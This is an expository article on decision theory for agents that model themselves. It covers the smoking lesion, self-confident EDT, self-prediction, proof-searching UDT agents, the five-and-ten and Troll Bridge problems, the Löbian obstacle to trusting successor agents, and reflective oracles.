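| Smoke-lover | 10 | −90 | 0 |
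| Other robot | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers, so smoking would be worth 10 to each of them. A CDT smoke-lover thinks there is only a one-half chance that it is a smoke-lover, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly about to be destroyed. It expects about 10 from smoking, so it smokes and gets 10.

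This success depends on what the other robots do. An EDT smoke-lover prefers to smoke only if at least 90 per cent of smokers are smoke-lovers, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If both types smoke only when exploring, smoking is no evidence of type, so the EDT robot also gets −40 from its calculation and abstains.

Another reader defended CDT with a different story that keeps the smoke-lover's payoffs. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody knows which kind they are. A magic sword leads good people to heroic deeds, which a good person values at 10, but it gives evil people a lifelong itch. If a good person thinks she is as likely to be evil as good, leaving the sword alone seems sensible. The case rules out introspection, so she can't notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword without the itch, conclude that she is good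 and pick it up.

The sword makes CDT's choice look reasonable given the information in the epistemic module. It doesn't show that the choice is best given everything inside the robot, because the decision module is already using a smoke-lover's utilities. In the discussion, Demski tried a rule meant to combine the advantages of both theories. It treats each act as evidence of the robot's type, then compares the act with its alternative while keeping that evidence fixed. This favours smoking in the original case, but with the new payoffs it favours abstaining if the robot thinks a non-smoker has an even chance of being a smoke-lover. When the reader pointed this out, Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had hoped.

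### Acting on preferences the agent doesn't know about

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) propose a different remedy in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*. They hold that people are often uncertain about their own beliefs, desires and available actions. For example, nobody can introspect well enough to distinguish a degree of belief of 0.523924357 from one of 0.523924358. In one of their cases, Jane thinks rain is 50 per cent likely, but she is only 50 per cent confident that this is her degree of belief. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if she doesn't have that degree of belief and costs her $1 if she does. The bet has a positive expected value by her own reckoning, so according to the usual theories, she should take it. But she cannot win, because she does think rain is 50 per cent likely.

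Isaacs and Levinstein call a decision theory self-confident if it calculates expected utility using the agent's probabilities conditional on her actual beliefs, utilities and options. If Jane followed such a theory, she would refuse the bet without ever finding out why it was bad. Isaacs and Levinstein also imagine someone building a robot servant, Hal, that will always be unsure of its own states. The builder can still program Hal's decision rule to use those states, which gives Hal the benefits of self-knowledge it doesn't have.

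This rule gives the best result for Demski's smoke-lovers with either set of payoffs. Given that it has a smoke-lover's utilities, a robot is certain to be destroyed. Smoking then yields −90 rather than −100 in the original case, and 10 rather than 0 in the altered case, so the robot smokes in both. Self-confident EDT and CDT agree here. The decision module would have to use its utility function to adjust the probabilities as well as to value the outcomes, but the epistemic module would still not know which type of robot it belonged to.

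Self-confident EDT can also replace the tickle defence for someone who feels no tickle. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version of Susan's case, she is offered a Camel but isn't sure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She believes that people who prefer one of the brands are especially likely to have a condition that causes cancer, but she isn't sure which brand it is. Accepting the Camel would be evidence about her preference, so ordinary EDT can recommend refusing. Given her actual preference, whatever it is, accepting gives her no further evidence about her health. She can therefore work out, without finding out which brand she prefers, that self-confident EDT recommends smoking.

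The disadvantage is that such agents may be unable to understand their own actions. To win a nickel, a self-confident agent would bet her life that she has exactly the beliefs and desires she in fact has, even though she expects to lose the bet and die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that an agent who doesn't know her own beliefs and desires can't reliably follow any decision theory from her own point of view, so she may as well follow one that leads her to win her bets.

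Isaacs and Levinstein's proposal is easiest to understand if utilities are real states that exist whether or not the agent knows about them. They lean towards this view and think it is a good model of at least some artificial agents, such as reinforcement learners that store expected reward as a number. If utilities only represent choices, an agent who accepts a bet at any odds would normally count as certain that she will win, so there would be no hidden uncertainty to describe. They address this problem by proving a representation theorem for self-confident EDT, which allows an agent to be unsure of facts about herself and still bet on them at any odds.

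### Whether a chooser can predict her own choice

Demski's robots have beliefs about how likely they are to smoke, and EDT seems to need such beliefs. The probability of K given A is usually defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so an agent using this definition needs a probability for its own act. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that someone who is still deciding shouldn't have one. Their argument differs from MacKay's, which concerned a prediction that someone else makes and the chooser hears. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) also distinguishes their claim from the question of whether full information about a free agent would always allow a prediction.

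Spohn argued in 1977 that probabilities for one's own acts play no role in a decision. A chooser takes the act she likes best, however likely she thinks she is to take it, so nobody could infer these probabilities from her choices or preferences.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about bets. Suppose Anna prefers tea to coffee and, just before she chooses, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she has tea. She should be willing to pay anything up to $1, because she can buy the ticket, choose tea and collect the money. If the highest price she would pay measures her degree of belief, she is already certain that she will have tea. Levi argues that coffee is then no longer an option for her, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out.

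Levi argues that probabilities for one's own acts are useless for deliberation, though he doesn't claim that having them is incoherent, and that a chooser shouldn't use them to calculate expected values. He therefore rejects both Jeffrey's version of EDT and CDT wherever the two disagree. To find the probability of a lesion given that she smokes, Susan would have to combine figures that also imply a probability of her smoking. Levi accepts theories that start with the probabilities of outcomes given each act. In his account, Anna's preference determines her choice without a prediction, and her self-model contains no probability for the act until she has decided.

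In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the assumption that degrees of belief are betting rates. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars to do so, he would become much less confident, because the offer would keep him awake. A bet on one's own choice similarly interferes with that choice. He also holds that an option remains available even when someone is sure she won't take it. For example, Anna can be certain that she will have tea and still be able to have coffee.

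Hájek thinks choosers usually have better evidence about their choices than onlookers do, since they can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. Eells relied on the same kind of inclination, or "tickle", but as evidence about the lesion rather than the choice. Forbidding degrees of belief about one's own choices would also have odd consequences. If Hájek is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he couldn't have a degree of belief about whether she will worry.

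He replies to Spohn that some models of decision give these probabilities a role. In Brian Skyrms's model, a chooser starts with a probability for each option and uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities. She raises the probability of any option that looks better than her current state of indecision and recalculates, repeating these steps until one option has a probability close to 1. Her predictions of her own choice are then part of the mechanism that selects the action, and her utilities affect the choice by changing those predictions.

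Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, also defends beliefs about one's own acts. A Newcomb problem is a choice, like Susan's, in which an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. Joyce holds that a chooser's beliefs about her available acts are closely tied to the immediate causes of those acts, so she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. Even if most people like Susan smoke, her decision not to would be better evidence of what she will do. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and that they count against EDT. On his account, a decision that is still forming gives the self-model evidence about the act, whatever part preferences play in forming it.

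According to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019), Joyce and the tradition that began with Frank Ramsey disagree mostly about words. Joyce calls the state that leads to an act a belief, while the Ramsey tradition calls it an intention, but both agree that it can have a content and a degree. Joyce also accepts that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, which Liu and Price consider the most important part of Levi's view.

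Liu and Price show that it is easy to add the missing probabilities to a model. Suppose someone carries a digital assistant that estimates how likely he is to perform each act. If we count its estimates as his whenever he has none of his own, he has probabilities for the acts he is considering. But like Alexander's side module, the assistant predicts the choice without contributing to it. Whether the estimates belong to the agent depends on what we include in the agent, and adding them to the model doesn't show that he uses them to decide.

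Katia Vavova argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek misses the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. An example in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) suggests why the thesis is attractive. A friend who has come into some money says he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do from what he has done before. His prediction may be well supported, but he is speculating about something that is his to decide.

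### Intentions that make themselves true

In 1989, David Velleman argued that an intention is a prediction. When Anna decides to have tea, she comes to believe that she will have it, and the belief helps to make itself true because she wants to know and understand what she is doing. If she expects to make tea, she would be puzzled to find herself making coffee, so the expectation gives her an additional motive to make tea.

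Before Anna decides, she might therefore be able to predict correctly either that she will have tea or that she will have coffee, since whichever prediction she accepted would come true. Liu and Price note that Velleman called this epistemic freedom. Anna is like the chooser who goes along with whatever prediction she hears, except that she makes the prediction herself. A chooser who always defied her own predictions couldn't form an intention of this kind.

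The account distinguishes Anna from the gambling friend. He predicts from his record, as an onlooker would, and expects his prediction to be true whether or not he makes it. Anna doesn't need prior evidence that she will have tea, because her acceptance of the prediction provides it. One worry is that she still needs a reason to accept one prediction rather than the other. Velleman can reply that her ordinary desires provide one. If she prefers tea, she has a reason to accept the prediction that leads to tea. Her preference then affects the act partly through her self-model, which is part of the mechanism that produces the act.

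Critics object that people can intend to do things they don't expect to do. In Michael Bratman's example, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he often rides past without thinking. He seems to intend to stop without believing he will. Velleman could say that the cyclist only has a goal of stopping, but this makes Velleman's account narrower than the everyday notion of intention.

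Velleman's condition also excludes some agents that predict themselves accurately. Alexander's side module might learn to forecast every shot the robot fires, but it could not intend any of them, because its forecasts have no effect on the laser.

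## Agents that reason about their own source code

A programmer can give an agent everything Demski's robots lacked: its complete source code, an exact definition of what it wants and plenty of time to reason about both. The agent can still choose the worse of two options, even if everything it has proved about them is true. The mistake comes from how it works out what would happen if it chose an option that it won't choose.

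### An agent that searches for proofs

In the forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev describes a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent, both written as short computer programs. agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and world() runs agent() and returns the resulting utility. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own, which Kleene's theorem allows. It is uncertain only about the results of calculations it hasn't done yet.

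The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". When the search ends, it picks the proved sentence with the largest u and returns the action a from that sentence.

Slepnev applies this to Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take just a closed box or also take a second box holding $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to take both. In Slepnev's version, world() runs agent() once to determine whether to fill the closed box and again to see which boxes the player takes. Short proofs show that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one.

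Only one of these two proofs starts from a true premise, since the agent takes only one of the actions. In logic, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false, so "taking both boxes yields a billion" is true of an agent that takes one box. But if the agent's proof system is sound, the agent never proves this sentence. If it did, it would take both boxes and get 1,000, and the system would have proved something false. Whichever sentence the agent acts on, its action makes the premise true, so an agent with a sound proof system gets the utility stated in that sentence.

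This argument rules out the agent overrating an action, but the agent can still underrate one. One of Slepnev's readers imagined a search that finds "action 1 yields 5" and "action 2 yields 1,000". The agent will take action 2 and get 1,000, but this doesn't show what it would have got from action 1. The statement "action 1 yields 5" may be true only because the agent doesn't take action 1.

### The choice as the output of a computation

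Slepnev's agent is one way to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein explain UDT's two main ideas in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015).

One idea is that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a computation, which may be running in more than one place. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent using CDT assigns some probability p to the other's cooperation and holds it fixed. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1. An agent using UDT considers what follows from each output of the algorithm they share. It gets 2 if the algorithm outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so it cooperates.

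The other idea is to choose a whole policy before taking any observations into account. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher who has a trading agent's source code can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a CDT agent pays, and the researcher can predict this.

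A proof-searching version of UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. The best is 0, with no blackmail. The agent first looks for a proof that a policy of paying leads to 0 and finds none. It then looks for a proof that a policy of refusing leads to 0. This proof exists because the researcher's prediction depends on the same algorithm. The agent therefore refuses, and the researcher never releases the virus. This procedure defines the best choice exactly, but nobody could run it, because it requires a way to tell whether a proof exists.

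Good predictions can also cost such an agent money. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

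### Preference as a definition

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov points out that world() takes no inputs, so its output is fixed. Slepnev's agent still controls the output, in the sense that the output depends logically on what the agent decides. Nesov calls this ambient control. Later in 2010 he extended the idea from programs to definitions of any kind and used it to say what a preference is.

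Nesov's agent reasons in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. He adds two constants to the theory. A stands for the action the agent actually takes, and U for the utility that actually results. One set of axioms defines A, for example by transcribing the agent's program. A separate set defines U. The agent then tries to prove what Nesov calls moral arguments, which are sentences of the form

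A = a ⇒ U = u,

where a is an action that the agent can recognise and carry out directly. When its time runs out, it performs the action in the moral argument with the highest u.

Nesov uses "preference" to mean the definition of U, not a ranking, which is the usual meaning, or the value of U. Suppose one drinks machine defines U as 5 if it serves coffee and 4 if it serves tea, while another defines U as 5 whatever it serves. If both serve coffee, U is 5 for both. But the first can prove that U would be lower if it served tea, while the second can prove only that U would be the same for every drink. So their preferences differ in Nesov's sense, even though their actions and utilities are the same.

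The agent works out its ranking of actions later. It can combine its moral arguments into a utility function that gives a value to every possible action, and Nesov shows that this function is unique unless some action leads to a contradiction. Once the agent has these arguments, it no longer needs the original definition of U, because the arguments and the definition of A together determine U.

The definition of U need not mention the agent. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, a reader described a Newcomb program that runs two programs called agent1() and agent2(), while the agent refers to itself only as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three are equivalent, it decides as before. Another reader objected that a preference should be the function a program computes, since many programs compute the same function. But an agent with limited time may find a proof using one version of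 a program and miss it using another. Its actions can therefore depend on how its preference is worded, even when the wording doesn't change the utilities.

This kind of agent's preference is clearly located in a set of premises from which the agent reasons. Its moral arguments depend on these premises and on the definition of A, which is a self-model. The premises and the self-model are both parts of the mechanism that produces the agent's actions.

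If Nesov's agent is consistent, it never proves what it will do before it does it. Suppose it proves that A = 2 and still has time left to search. Then "A = 1" is false, so the agent can prove "A = 1 ⇒ U = 100,000", even if no outcome is worth that much. This moral argument gives a higher utility than the others, so the agent performs action 1, which contradicts its proof that A = 2.

Knowing the outcome in advance causes similar trouble. If the agent has proved that U = 1,000 and then proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 500", action 1 would make U equal to both numbers. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the agent can also prove "A = 1 ⇒ U = 100,000".

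Spohn and Levi held that a deliberating agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own acts. Nesov's result supports a narrower claim about conclusive proofs and one type of agent. The action is still knowable, since an onlooker with more time can prove that A = 2 without affecting anything.

Soares and Fallenstein show that this protection disappears when the agent reasons about someone else. In their example, a program's only instruction is to return "Low", which yields 1, while "Medium" would yield 2 and "High" would yield 3. An analyst who uses proof-based UDT to find the program's best option can prove that it never returns "Medium". The analyst can therefore also prove "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3", and may recommend "Medium". This can't happen when a UDT agent considers itself, because it would adopt any policy that it had proved it wouldn't adopt. They wonder whether it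 makes sense to ask what would happen if the program "chose" something else, or if a rock with the word "Low" written on it did.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent with a slightly different search rule can prove its own action early and be misled by the proof. The example depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem concerns formal systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable",

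□(□P → P) → □P.

Under Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the statement seems like something a reliable system should accept for every P.

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell outline the proof in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). It uses a sentence S that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Assume the system has proved that P is true if provable. Suppose S is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it proves that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, and by the assumption P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true. This is what S states, so the system has proved S. Since S is provable, P follows.

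In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to a simple choice. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money. The world program returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, the utility is x, and if I take 10, the utility is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

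It seems that the agent will find no such proof and will take the $10. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, the utility is 5, and if the agent takes the $10, the utility is 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is also true.
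5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use nothing except the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can prove line 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent has made no logical error and everything it has proved is true, so more thought wouldn't help. The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* attributes the problem to the agent's rule, which amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take the $5". This rule is flawed because a proof that the agent will do something is not a reason to do it.

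The eight lines don't use the payment for the $10 note. Line 4 holds whatever that payment is, so the agent would take the $5 even if it changed. The definition of utility ranks ten above five, but this ranking makes no difference to the choice, so it fails List and Menzies's test for being a cause. An observer who saw only the choice would say that the agent prefers $5 to $10.

Limiting the length of the search doesn't help if the limit is large. In 2019, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives it from a weaker assumption about how long a system's proofs about its own proofs have to be.

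The bounded theorem can also lead to behavior the programmer wants. Suppose a program playing a prisoner's dilemma reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove, within k steps, that the opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, a short enough proof of cooperation would make both programs cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for any large enough k, so both cooperate. Their cooperation is self-fulfilling, like the choice of the $5. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops a family of such programs.

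The five-and-ten agent's program treats the notes unequally, since only the $5 needs a proof, but a spurious proof can also mislead an agent that treats them equally. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that stops at the first proof it finds about both notes and takes the note with the higher proven value. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each note yields its face value. But if someone rewrites the world program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, that proof gets longer. The spurious proof hardly does, because it can bypass the complications, so with enough of them the agent finds the spurious proof first.

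### Uncertainty about hardware

A real agent can't be sure that its hardware will carry out its program, so perhaps it could never prove what action it will take. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty often doesn't help, partly because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the same spurious reasoning to the case where it does.

If an agent that calculates with probabilities is certain it won't take an action, the expected utility of that action is undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Allowing for a small chance of a fault makes the expected utility defined, but it may be misleading. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably do many other harmful things.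 So it expects disaster on the right and goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, it could be avoiding a safe path and never find out.

People also make odd predictions about actions they are sure they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her prediction does no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent makes its odd prediction about the better one.

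### Acting against one's own predictions

Researchers have proposed a more direct repair called the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes that action. Such an agent resembles the defiant chooser, except that it defies its own prediction. If its proof system is consistent, it never finds a proof that it won't take the $10.

The rule stops the five-and-ten argument at line 2. Even if P is provable, the agent takes the $5 only if it hasn't also proved that it won't take the $10. Its proof system can't prove that no such proof exists. Doing so would prove the system consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, so line 5 no longer follows.

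Exploration has a similar effect on agents that learn. An agent that occasionally acts at random gathers evidence about every action, provided it can't tell when it is about to explore. But Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where this evidence misleads. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not reject the agent over a single random theft, which he may not foresee or may see no point in punishing, but he would reject it for having a policy of stealing. So exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action at random, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action for a reason.

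*Troll Bridge*, a forum post in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, argues against the chicken rule. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10, and the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the purely logical version, a dumb reason means that the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, and stays off the bridge by default.

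Suppose the agent crosses even though it can prove that crossing yields −10. Its program allows this only if it has also proved that crossing yields a higher number. Its proof system has then proved that crossing yields two different numbers, and since the agent does cross, the system is inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this implication itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing yields −10, and it wades through the stream instead.

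An agent that acts only on proofs can defensibly stay off the bridge, because it can't prove that its proof system is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed but is certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross the bridge, which is harder to justify. Demski gives this agent a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing increased it by 10, however unlikely it thought a fault in its logic was.

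Random exploration fails in the same way if the troll also counts it as a dumb reason for crossing. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that one kind of learning agent could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, and then stop permanently once it found the argument.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane because, to cross, it would have to prove that crossing was a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that this described the argument, but compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a lunatic would play it. She can't know that until she has worked out the move's consequences, and those don't include her playing the rest of the game like a lunatic. He regards Troll Bridge as a better version of the smoking lesion problem. In both, the agent evaluates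 an action as though it had observed itself taking it. Susan refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of a lesion, just as the Troll Bridge agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of a flaw in its logic.

The troll is contrived, and Demski doesn't expect trolls to matter much in practice. The example is still important because it leaves designers without a good option. If they drop the chicken rule, spurious proofs return, and these are much more common than trolls.

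### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem causes a different problem for an agent that builds a successor or rewrites itself. Suppose a drinks machine serves a drink only if its proof system, T, proves that the drink is safe for its owner. Before building a better machine that follows the same rule and also uses T, it tries to prove that the new machine will never serve anything harmful.

The old machine knows that every drink the new one serves will come with a proof of safety in T. To conclude that these drinks will be safe, it needs the step "if T proves that this drink is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only for drinks that T already proves safe. The old machine would have to check every drink itself, so the new machine would be pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a paper that Yudkowsky announced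 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, whose goals then repeat like the pattern on a tiled floor.

A machine can verify a successor that uses a weaker logical system. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each system in the chain can then prove less than the one before, so a machine that keeps improving its hardware loses some of its ability to reason each time.

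*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows a problem with letting the machine act on weaker grounds, such as a proof that a proof of safety exists. Suppose a machine may serve a drink if it proves either that the drink is safe or that its safety is provable. It could then prove "either the drink is safe or its safety is provable" and still not be permitted to serve it, although a proof of either half would have been enough. No consistent extension of the system can fix this by allowing a general step from "provable" to "true".

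*Embedded Agency* describes a danger of abandoning proof altogether, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that trusts its future selves without good reason puts off a task forever because it can always do it later. A good theory would give an agent reason to trust its future self without predicting exactly what that self will do, as a driver plans a route through a new city without planning every step. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant knew of results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an outcome above some threshold rather than the best one.

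Some later work changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and offers two weaker logics that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimates that later arguments can overturn. An estimator could raise its estimate after learning that a supporting argument exists, even without seeing it. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this kind of self-trust, although the paper calls it only plausible.

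In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such agents. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other. Demski et al. sketch a proof that an agent which chooses its entire policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the utility of a policy depends only on the behaviour it produces. The proof is easy because every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves the same way without any modification. But such an agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust.

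An agent that makes its decisions one at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. Demski and colleagues obtain a result for this kind of agent by assuming that it never faces such traps. They consider the assumption unjustifiable because the agent's trust in itself then rests only on a belief that its own decisions are good.

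### Whether correct preferences and self-knowledge are enough

The five-and-ten agent shows that correct preferences and complete self-knowledge are not enough for correct action. Its utility is defined correctly and it has the full text of both programs, but it takes the $5 because it has no sound way to work out what would happen if it took the $10.

An agent can assign accurate probabilities to sentences about its actions and still choose badly. One of Slepnev's readers imagined such an agent in a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent is 99 per cent sure that action 1 implies a utility of 1 and that action 2 implies a utility of 5, so it takes action 2. Both sentences turn out to be true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1. Scoring the agent's beliefs for accuracy therefore wouldn't reveal the fault.

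Soares and Fallenstein reach the same conclusion without Löb's theorem. A CDT agent learns that it will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and each would get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If its only chance to rewrite itself came after the copying, it would decline, because it would then regard the copy's choice as fixed. Its preferences are the same at both times. Soares and Fallenstein therefore describe what an agent optimises as a combination of its preferences and its method of evaluating alternatives.

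An engineer outside the five-and-ten problem can easily find the right answer by replacing the agent in the world program with a constant, running the program once with 5 and once with 10, and comparing the results. The agent could do the same to its own model of the world. This works as long as the agent can find every place where the world depends on its choice. If the world contains a copy of the agent under another name, replacing only the calls to agent() leaves the copy's action unchanged, and the agent makes the same mistake as CDT in the prisoner's dilemma. Proof-searching agents detect such copies automatically, but spurious proofs can lead them to the wrong choice.

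Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct answers about what would have happened, and that each agent invents its own. They think the puzzle would remain, because people reliably take the $10 and nobody has yet written down how.

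## Learning agents that predict their own actions

An agent that lacks its own source code, or the time to prove things about it, can still learn about itself from experience. It can predict its next action from what has happened so far, as it would predict any other event. This requires hypotheses about itself, which the standard theory of ideal learning agents does not provide.

### Why AIXI has no hypothesis about itself

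The ideal agent in that theory is AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and produce its percepts. A percept combines an observation with a reward. A program whose shortest description is K bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so AIXI favours simple hypotheses. Suppose the hypothesis "every button press gives a reward" takes 10 bits and "every second button press gives a reward" takes 13. The simpler hypothesis starts with eight times the weight, but one press without a reward rules it out. To find the action with the highest expected reward, AIXI considers every percept that might follow each action, its best response to each percept, the percepts that might follow that response, and so on.

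AIXI's preference comes from its rewards and its planning rule. It has no self-model, so pressing the button doesn't change any weights until AIXI sees the result.

AIXI can't simply add itself to its list of hypotheses. No program that always finishes can make AIXI's predictions. If one could, someone could write another program that runs it, finds which of two percepts it considers less likely, and produces that percept. The new program would be on AIXI's list, so AIXI should eventually learn to predict it, but every prediction would be wrong. AIXI's list also includes processes that a program can only approximate, with estimates that rise towards the right value. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI's weighted mixture of hypotheses is a process of this kind, but the agent that plans with the mixture is not. A program can't tell how much further its estimates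 will rise, so it may never determine which of two actions is better.

This becomes a problem when a second AIXI is part of the environment. A theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that an agent's predictions approach the truth if the agent gives the true environment some positive weight, even if that environment keeps changing. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. Two AIXIs have no grain of truth about each other, and we can't fix this by adding the missing policies one at a time. Suppose Anna and Ben are two such agents. If Anna adds Ben's policy to her list of possible policies, her beliefs change, and her best policy may change as a result. Ben then has to add her new policy, which may change his own. The list therefore has to contain from the start the best policies for agents that use it.

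### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to build such a list in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could. Their reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. A machine can ask whether some machine, possibly itself, has a chance greater than p of giving a certain output. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is above p and no if it is below. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

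Because the oracle can randomise, it can handle the defiant chooser, for whom no definite prediction comes true. Suppose a drinks machine asks the oracle whether the machine has more than a 50 per cent chance of picking coffee. It picks tea if the answer is yes and coffee if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine picks coffee with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so the machine would never pick coffee.
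- If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer no, so the machine would always pick coffee.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so 1 − x must be 0.5. The oracle therefore answers yes or no at random with equal probability, and the machine picks each drink half the time. If the machine asked about a 70 per cent chance instead, then by the same reasoning the oracle would answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

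The oracle gives the machine a correct probability, but not a forecast of which drink it will pick. If the machine follows the oracle's answer, picking coffee after a yes and tea after a no, three kinds of oracle satisfy the rules: one that always answers yes, one that always answers no, and one that answers by flipping a fair coin. The machine's program doesn't determine which kind of oracle it has, so the oracle's answer is one of the causes of the machine's choice.

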